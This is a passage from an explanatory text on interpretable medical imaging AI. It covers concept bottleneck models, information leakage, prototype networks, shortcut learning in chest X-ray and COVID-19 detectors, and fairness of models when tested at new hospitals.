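An additive model works well when the variables already have names, but an X-ray supplies only pixels. A concept bottleneck model therefore predicts named findings first and computes the diagnosis from them alone:

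ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns the image x into one score per finding, and a second, usually much simpler model f turns those scores into the diagnosis ŷ. A clinician sees the list of findings and can overwrite any score, and f then recalculates the diagnosis.

Suppose a pneumothorax model uses two findings, a visible lung edge and an area without lung markings (the fine lines that blood vessels make on an X-ray):

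score = σ(4 × lung edge + 2 × absent markings − 3)

| Patient | Lung edge | Absent markings | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated pneumothorax, as predicted | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Same patient, lung edge corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in, as predicted | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Same patient, lung edge corrected | 0 | 0.1 | −2.8 | 0.06 |

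In the untreated patient, the network missed a faint lung edge. The radiologist sees it and changes the score to 1, and the model now detects the pneumothorax. In the recovered patient, the network reported a lung edge that isn't there, because it learned to associate the edge with drains. Drains are not on the list of findings, so the shortcut is now in g, which a clinician cannot read. A radiologist can still correct the result for this patient, but the network will make the same error with the next patient who has a drain.

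Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two parts. Independent training teaches f from the true findings. Sequential training first trains g and then teaches f from its predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

L = L_diagnosis + λ Σⱼ L_finding j

where a larger λ puts more weight on getting the findings right.

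They tested the models on grading osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The root mean square error, a measure of the typical error in grades, was 0.441 for an ordinary network, 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with either of the other two methods. The bottleneck therefore did not make the grades less accurate. The bottleneck models also predicted the findings more accurately, with an average error of about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for linear probes trained afterwards on the ordinary network.

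Correcting two findings per knee X-ray reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the corrections came from labels stored with the data, not from a radiologist using the model. Knee grading also suits this approach unusually well, because radiologists assess the grade directly from these findings. For many diseases, the image may contain useful evidence that no list of findings covers.

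Corrections can make a model worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in joint training, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the diagnosis had come to depend on scores that no longer matched their labels. Independent training did slightly worse than the other methods without corrections, but it gave the best results when all ten findings were corrected, because its f had learned from true findings.

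Clinicians can also restrict f before training. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist specify which of six diagnoses could cause each of 11 findings. Pneumothorax, for example, has a strong link to absent lung markings and none to an enlarged heart. The model gives the probability of finding k as

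P(cₖ = 1) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

where the product covers the diagnoses that are present, ηⱼₖ is the strength of diagnosis j's link to the finding, and λₖ (unrelated to the λ above) allows for other causes. If pneumonia has a strength of 0.6 for cloudy areas, heart failure 0.5 and other causes 0.1, a patient with both diseases has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82 of showing them. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the findings to the diagnoses. Training can adjust the strength of a link but cannot add one that the radiologist ruled out.

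### When people make the corrections

Recent medical studies confirm that true findings improve the diagnosis, though by very different amounts. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, replaced every wrongly predicted finding with the correct one and obtained these AUROCs:

| Task | Predicted findings | Corrected findings |
|---|---|---|
| Masses on mammograms | 0.825 | 0.836 |
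| Calcifications on mammograms | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 0.764 | 0.903 |

The large gain for lung nodules may come partly from the labels. Radiologists' ratings supplied both the findings and the judgement of whether a nodule was malignant, so the two are likely to agree. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes a similar experiment on skin lesions, in which a language model makes the diagnosis from the findings. Using the true findings improved balanced accuracy on every dataset.

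These experiments assume a clinician who knows which findings are wrong and never makes a mistake. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let real clinicians change the model's findings. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the findings. These changes mostly made the findings more accurate but generally did not improve the model's diagnosis, and only 14 altered it. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the findings differently from the doctors.

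The study was small, and the researchers classified 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments that a doctor might make just to see how the model responded, rather than to correct a finding. But the study shows why a correct list of findings may not be enough. If f gives little weight to the finding that a doctor considers decisive, correcting that finding will have little effect.

A larger study used tasks outside medicine. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 members of the public to identify fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. About a third of the participants who could correct the model's concepts never did.

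| Task | Accuracy with at least one correction | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 88% | 79% |
| Emails | 82% | 83% |

The sparrow concepts, such as a striped chest, were easy to see, whereas the email concepts, such as time pressure, required more judgement. People who made corrections may also have been more motivated, but this would not explain why only the sparrow task benefited. Many signs in medical images probably resemble the email concepts, because observers often disagree about findings (*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, 2026). Busy clinicians also have time to check only a few findings. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, therefore limits the number of corrections and notes that their value depends on which findings people check.

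### Information that leaks through the scores

Bottleneck models are called faithful by design because f calculates its output only from the scores for the findings. But a score can contain information about more than the finding it is named after. Suppose g gives a lung edge a score of 0.7 when there is no drain and 0.9 when there is one. A radiologist would interpret both scores as "lung edge present", but f can use the difference to detect the drain.

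Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the diagnosis as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The inequality means the predicted score Ĉᵢ gives more information about the diagnosis Y than the true finding Cᵢ does. Joint training encourages leakage because g can reduce the diagnostic error by encoding extra useful information in the scores.

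According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. If a radiologist changes a concept score from 0.7 to 1, the model may respond as if a drain had appeared. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also measures leakage between concepts. If the score for absent lung markings contains information about the lung edge, some of the old evidence about the edge remains in that score after the radiologist corrects the edge score.

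Developers can test for leakage by giving each training image the findings of another, randomly chosen image and retraining the model. The finding labels then contain no information about the image or its diagnosis, so if the model still predicts the diagnosis well, information must be leaking through the scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other, and found no sign of leakage in its own model but strong leakage in an existing one that reads the class from continuous concept scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

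A test that only removes findings is less informative. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), setting every finding score above 0.1 to zero reduced the diagnostic AUROC from 0.867 to 0.702. The drop shows that the diagnosis depended on those scores. But 0.702 is still well above chance, even though all the remaining scores were between 0 and 0.1. Small differences between scores that a clinician would read as "absent" may therefore have carried diagnostic information.

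One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. This removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but it also removes uncertainty, so a faint lung edge counts as much as an obvious one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that confining some models to the named concepts can substantially reduce their accuracy. Developers can add a bypass that carries other information from the image to the diagnosis, but Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then cleanly correct a single finding, because the bypass may also carry evidence of it. Some leakage may be acceptable in a model that only has to predict, but it is much harder to accept in one that clinicians are meant to control.

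### The cost of labelling findings

A standard bottleneck model needs experts to label every finding in every training image, which is expensive. However, these labels can reduce the number of images needed. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

Ma and Gilhuijs reduced the cost by using general knowledge about how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant lesions. For patients without labelled findings, training pushes the average predicted score towards the known frequency. The same knowledge sets the starting weights of f:

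wₖ = logit P(malignant | finding k present) − logit P(malignant | finding k absent)

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. If 80% of masses with a spiky edge are malignant but only 40% of the others are, the starting weight is 1.39 − (−0.41) = 1.79 after rounding. With labels for only 10% of patients, the average AUROC for the findings in breast masses was 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard bottleneck model. It was 0.787 instead of 0.650 for calcifications, and 0.642 instead of 0.597 for lung nodules. The saving is smaller than it looks, because the team calculated the frequencies from the full set of labels. A hospital would need to have such statistics already.

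Other developers avoid manual labels. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract findings from radiology reports. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) converts a finished medical network into a bottleneck model by mapping its activations to the shared space of BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model, so that clinicians can correct concepts without retraining the whole network. But vision-language models can be very poor at fine detail. When Ma and Gilhuijs used two specialised ones to recognise findings without further training, the AUROCs were around 0.50, no better than guessing. In a model with such labels, the concept names would look convincing to a clinician, but their scores would be almost meaningless.

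### Comparing an image with learned examples

Prototype models avoid the need to put every visual detail into words. They store typical image parts from the training data, and base the diagnosis on how closely parts of a new image resemble them. ProtoPNet, the design behind most medical versions, computes the similarity between an image part with activations z and a prototype p as

s(z, p) = ln[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

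where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between them and ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, while a squared distance of 4 gives only 0.2. For each prototype, the model takes the best match anywhere in the image. It then adds up the matches to get the score for a class:

class score = Σₖ wₖ × max over parts z of s(z, pₖ)

A clinician sees part of the new image beside the prototype, along with how similar the two are and how much weight the prototype has in the decision. If a prototype shows an artefact, a developer can set its weight to zero, although other prototypes may contain the same information.

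*IAIA-BL* (2021), by Barnett and colleagues, applies a variation of this design to the edges of breast masses on mammograms. Its prototypes include the thin spikes of spiculated masses, the fuzzy borders of indistinct ones and the clear borders of circumscribed ones. Radiologists had marked the relevant areas in detail on some of the training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded outside these areas, much as developers can penalise attributions in ordinary networks. Its explanations highlighted the lesion more often and healthy tissue less often than ProtoPNet's did.

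The annotations therefore let clinicians influence which image regions the model learns to use. They give less control over what it detects there, because a prototype inside the marked area could still respond to brightness instead of spikes. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), learns prototypes at several scales, so some can represent a whole mass and others a fine detail of its edge.

Without such guidance, results have been mixed. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applied ProtoPNet to breast masses and had its explanations assessed clinically. The explanations were highly plausible for malignant masses but not for benign ones, and the classifications were not good enough for clinical use. Radiologists also usually find malignant masses easier to characterise, so the weakness on benign masses may partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

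Prototype models base their predictions on the similarities they display, which makes them more faithful in one respect than a separate attribution method. But the model measures similarity between activations, while a clinician compares pictures. Two image parts can look different to a person despite having nearly the same activations, or look the same despite having different ones. If a prototype stored faint noise like that planted by Boland and colleagues, a radiologist would see two pieces of breast tissue and probably look for a resemblance in their shape. The displayed patch can also mislead about location, since activations deep in a network may depend on a much larger area of the image.

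A developer can check this by changing one property of the image at a time, such as contrast, noise or the shape of the edge, and recording the similarity to the prototype. If the similarity falls when the noise changes but not when the spikes disappear, the prototype doesn't represent the feature it appears to show.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The comparisons vary too much to support a general rule:

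| Task and measure | Readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, AUROC | 0.858, additive with pairs | 0.849, boosted trees |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days, AUROC | 0.783, additive with pairs | 0.784, boosted trees |
| Knee osteoarthritis, error in grade | 0.418, joint bottleneck | 0.441, ordinary network |
| Six chest X-ray labels, AUROC | 0.797, radiologist-guided bottleneck | 0.683, ordinary network |
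| 200 bird species, share wrong | 19.9%, joint bottleneck | 17.5%, ordinary network |

There is strong evidence that readable models can compete on health records. The readmission model learned from 195,901 patients and almost matched the best alternative. On the pneumonia data, the 1990s neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 and the additive model with pairs beat logistic regression by 0.014, so a model that doctors could read achieved most of the network's advantage. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and no clinician would inspect them all. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their contribution to an individual patient's risk, which helps to explain one prediction but could leave a dangerous curve elsewhere in the model unnoticed.

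For images, the result depends more on the task. Bottleneck models did better on knees, where the findings largely determine the grade. On birds, independent training raised the error to 24.0%. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model alter its concepts, but this also makes the concepts less trustworthy. The bottleneck models' large advantage on chest X-rays may not come from their design. Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports, so the bottleneck models learned from more of each report than the ordinary network did.

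Other medical comparisons show small differences. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, compared an ordinary network with one that had also learned dermatologists' explanations. On images from the same source, the explainable model had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, against 83.6% for the ordinary network. On an external test, the figures were 76.9% and 77.1%. The explainable model needed an extra output layer, also trained on images without annotations, to generalise this well. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* found no significant difference between its bottleneck model and a black box, but the study had only 508 images from one centre and could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance.

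Comparing models on data from the training source can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making them readable, because an ordinary network may owe part of its accuracy to shortcuts. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background and then changing the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. The concepts helped because species with different backgrounds shared them, so the background was less useful for predicting any one concept. Concepts would help less against a shortcut such as chest drains if the drains accompanied both the diagnosis and the findings that the model used to reach it.

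## What the findings say about performance and error

A performance test records whether a prediction was right, while inspection aims to show which features produced it. Together they distinguish four cases, illustrated here for pneumothorax:

| | Valid features | Invalid features |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | The model detects a collapsed lung from its edge | The model detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain |
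| Wrong prediction | The edge is faint, and the model misses the collapse | The lung has re-expanded, but the model reports a collapse because the drain is still in |

Accuracy on a standard test set measures how often a model is right, not which features it uses. Suppose the test set contains 50 healthy people and 50 patients with pneumothorax, 40 of whom have been treated with a chest drain. One model detects lung edges and misses ten faint ones, while another detects drains and misses the ten untreated patients. If neither raises a false alarm, both are 90% accurate. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the edge detector would still find about 80% of pneumothorax cases, but the drain detector would find none.

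How to fix a model's errors depends on their cause. A model that misses faint edges may need sharper images or more examples of small lung collapses, while one that relies on chest drains needs different training data. The dermatology audit found that one smartphone app produced both reasonable and unreasonable false alarms.

### Models that recognised the hospital

A test at another hospital can distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't, if the shortcut stops working there. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from these two sources and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

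A difference in disease rates had inflated the internal figure. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. The AUROC is calculated by comparing each patient with pneumonia to each patient without it, and in roughly three quarters of these pairs the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this could not help, the network reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its result in Indiana was therefore in line with its real ability.

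Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Maps similar to Grad-CAM showed that it used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it as NIH with at least 95% certainty. Because these maps explained the hospital classifier, they show what information was available to the pneumonia model but not whether that model used it.

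The evidence of use came from an experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in the cohort | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
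| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% at NIH, 1% at Mount Sinai | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% at NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on internal test X-rays and the worse it performed on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia.

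Training at a single hospital would not necessarily stop a model from using where an X-ray was taken to predict disease. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

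### COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a popular kind of detector whose positive and negative X-rays came from separate sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The detector did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks lost as much, so the model's complexity did not explain the drop.

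In this study, explanations helped find the cause. Attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team then trained generators to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

The researchers confirmed two of these suspicions by editing images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions in the expected direction, significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image, which imitated a difference in how patients were positioned, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

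Even the performance that the detector retained in Spain was not all valid. In both collections, positive and negative patients were positioned differently, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detector's performance came from signs of the disease. A model can therefore pass an external test and still belong in the right-hand column of the table.

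Some differences between sources, such as sharpness or contrast, have no specific location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each trained to detect one such property. If a network can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the property it detects is a potential shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

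Models have continued to perform worse at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) in external tests. Sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of these tests, so the typical problem was more false alarms.

### Medical questions that models answer without the image

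Withholding the image is a simple test for invalid features in vision-language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical benchmarks. They also built a harder set of 1,000 questions by filtering and repairing existing ones.

| What the models received | Six benchmarks | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
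| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the six benchmarks, 13 configurations of open models kept most of their accuracy without the image. Some of this accuracy is medically legitimate, since a doctor can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history. The problem arises when developers cite the score as evidence that a model can interpret images.

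Other clues had nothing to do with medicine. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. Removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones less often, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder overall.

Question-only accuracy on the harder set was 5.2%, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is probably because Wang and colleagues selected questions partly for difficulty and for dependence on the image, which favours questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. The same selection may partly explain the low score with all the information. When the team classified 70 errors on this set, the largest group, 29, came from faults in the questions or data rather than the model.

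### Whether inspection finds unsuspected shortcuts

Zech's and DeGrave's teams had reasons to suspect a shortcut, such as a fall in performance or an odd way of collecting data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone with no reason to suspect one.

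The team trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in one class of each. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, which is hard to notice. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the chosen class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared attribution maps with the structural similarity index, on which they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

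| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

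The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when a sound network ignored it, so a reader could have rejected a good model. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

The last row represents a user who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this user. The results for guided backpropagation support this directly, because the two networks' maps were very similar. The maps from the other two methods differed quite a lot, but in practice the user has no sound network for comparison, and even two sound networks can produce different maps.

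TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms. It detected the blur less reliably, even when the team tested for it. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not differ significantly between sound and faulty networks, so testing only those concepts would not have revealed the fault. The third type of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a faulty network, more of the listed images contained the planted signal, but only when the image being explained also contained it.

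The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

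The test is harsh in one respect, because a user who knows nothing about a tag will still see it if it appears on many of the images they inspect. SpRAy exposed unsuspected source tags in this way, and a radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains by reviewing errors. Inspection can therefore find an unsuspected shortcut if it is visible, common among the inspected images and recognisable as irrelevant. The blur fails the visibility condition. The dispute also remains unsettled for some methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

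### Locating a shortcut that people cannot see

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the maps statistically instead of having a person read them. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a disease model relies on an attribute such as sex, even if nobody can see where the image reveals it. It compares three models: the one under test, one trained to predict sex, and a reference model trained to detect the disease on data in which sex and disease are unrelated.

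OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution in each image and takes the median rank across the dataset. Suppose an invented X-ray has four regions, where 1 is the most important:

| Region | Reference model | Tested model | Sex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung base | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast shadow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoulders | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Image corner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

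The tested model and the sex model rank the regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.8. Some similarity could arise because both use regions that any disease model needs. OSCAR therefore predicts each model's ranks from the reference model's by linear regression and correlates what is left over:

ρ = corr(e_tested, e_sex)

Here e is the difference between a model's actual ranks and the predicted ones. In the example, ρ is 0.98, so the tested model departs from the reference in almost the same way as the sex model does. Each region's contribution to ρ is proportional to the product of its two differences, and the breast shadow contributes most. The lung base also contributes, because both models rank it lower than predicted. Since a region can be highlighted for this reason, a user should check the ranks before treating it as the source of the shortcut.

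The team tested OSCAR on models for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), trained on CheXpert images in which almost all patients with effusion were women. For a ResNet-50, ρ was about 0.9 and fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with effusion and women without it. A probe still predicted sex from the ResNet-50's activations, with an AUROC of 0.924 when the association was strongest and 0.909 when the data were balanced. The probe measured how well the activations encoded sex, which hardly changed, while OSCAR tracked the model's declining reliance on it.

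This does not solve the problem that Adebayo's team posed. OSCAR can locate an invisible shortcut, but the user has to suspect the attribute, have labels for it and train two extra models. The images also need to be roughly aligned, and the result shows where the signal is but not what it is. The p-values are probably too low, because the method shuffles regions as if they were independent, although neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map have similar values.

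Finding the suspicious regions did not help much in repairing the chest X-ray models. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of these regions during prediction. The ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group, defined by sex and disease, rose from 25.9% to 30.3%, but another network's fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. On photographs of faces, where a person's sex was a shortcut for predicting hair colour, the same repair raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Sex may be easier to isolate in a face than in an X-ray, where its signs are spread over much of the image.

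### When removing a shortcut improves performance

Whether a model does better without a shortcut depends on where it is tested. Suppose a shortcut gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients at the training hospital, and the valid signs give it for 85%:

| Model uses | Training hospital | New hospital, shortcut uninformative | New hospital, shortcut works as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 95% | 50% | 95% |
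| Valid signs only | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Removing the shortcut lowers performance by ten points at the training hospital and raises it by 35 at a hospital where the shortcut carries no information. Zech's cohorts show both effects in real data. The model trained with equal pneumonia rates had an internal AUROC 0.16 lower than the model trained on the most uneven Mount Sinai cohort, but its AUROC in Indiana was 0.09 higher. A developer who chose between these models by internal performance would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

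The last column gives reasons why external performance sometimes does not rise. A model that ignores chest drains, for example, may score lower at both hospitals, though it will be more useful for untreated patients. Performance can also stay flat because the model had barely used the shortcut or switches to another one. It can fall if removing the shortcut also erases real signs of disease, as may happen with age and glaucoma.

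Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of removing a known shortcut. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images, 95% of which showed either a woman without effusion or a man with it. The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often. Disentanglement instead splits the last representation into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for sex, and trains the network to minimise

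L = L_classification + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information.

The researchers tested the networks on the ordinary CheXpert test set, on one where sex and effusion were unrelated, and on an inverted one where 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. They repeated the experiment on retinal scans, where the disease sign was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The table gives AUROCs:

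| Method | Effusion, ordinary | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, ordinary | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The ordinary drusen test, which contained no filtered images, did not reveal the shortcut. For effusion, the best remedies also improved performance on the ordinary test set. This is consistent with the example above, because that test set lacked the extreme association between sex and effusion that the team had created in the training data. The remedies would be expected to reduce performance on a test set with the same association as the training data, but the benchmark did not include one.

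On effusion, rebalancing alone did nearly as well as the best combination, although a simple classifier could still recover sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced that accuracy to 54%, close to chance, but raised the inverted AUROC by only 0.01. Removing all trace of an attribute is therefore not always necessary. On the retinal scans, clear benefits appeared only when the association in training reached about 90%, so a developer with a weaker shortcut may gain little. Müller and Berens also caution that controlling one known shortcut does not rule out others.

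### Fairness at new hospitals

A model's average performance can improve while one group of patients still gets worse predictions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, whose probes for age, sex and race appeared earlier, reports on 3,456 chest X-ray models trained with different settings and methods for removing shortcuts. It defines the fairness gap for a disease as the difference between two groups in the share of patients with that disease whom the model misses. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

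Models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.81 for age in models that detect an enlarged heart and 0.59 for sex in models that detect pneumothorax. A correlation across many models does not mean that encoding causes the gap in each one, so these findings do not necessarily contradict the OSCAR results, where a model's encoding of an attribute was a poor guide to its reliance on it. Some of the methods in the study remove demographic information from the activations, so they may reduce both the encoding and the gap.

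At the training hospital, several methods closed the fairness gaps with little loss of AUROC, but other measures got worse. In models that predict whether an X-ray is free of findings, smaller fairness gaps were associated with larger calibration differences between groups and with lower average precision and F1 scores.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a model finds 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in every age group. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have the disease, 67% of flagged older patients will have it, but only 30% of flagged younger ones will. A single probability attached to the flag would be wrong for at least one group, even though the error rates are equal.

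Fairness also transferred less reliably than accuracy. Models with a higher AUROC at the training hospital generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair at new ones. The correlation between fairness at the training hospital and at new ones ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax, with groups defined by sex and race, to 0.98 for effusion, with groups defined by age. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model with no fairness gap at one hospital will have none at another.

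The models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so developers can use probes to choose between models before they have outside data. This is a rule of thumb, and a hospital would still need to measure error rates among its own patients.

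## Whether clinicians can detect a faulty model from its explanations

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by comparing thousands of images, or by editing images and running the model again. A clinician at work usually sees one patient, one prediction and one explanation. If clinicians can recognise a faulty strategy from this, explanations can protect patients, and developers can use clinicians' objections to work out what to repair. If they cannot, explanations may do harm, because a wrong diagnosis is easier to accept when it comes with a convincing reason.

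### Appropriate reliance

Clinicians should follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is the model's influence on what a person does, from trust, which is an attitude towards the model. A doctor can distrust a model and still follow it, for instance when short of time.

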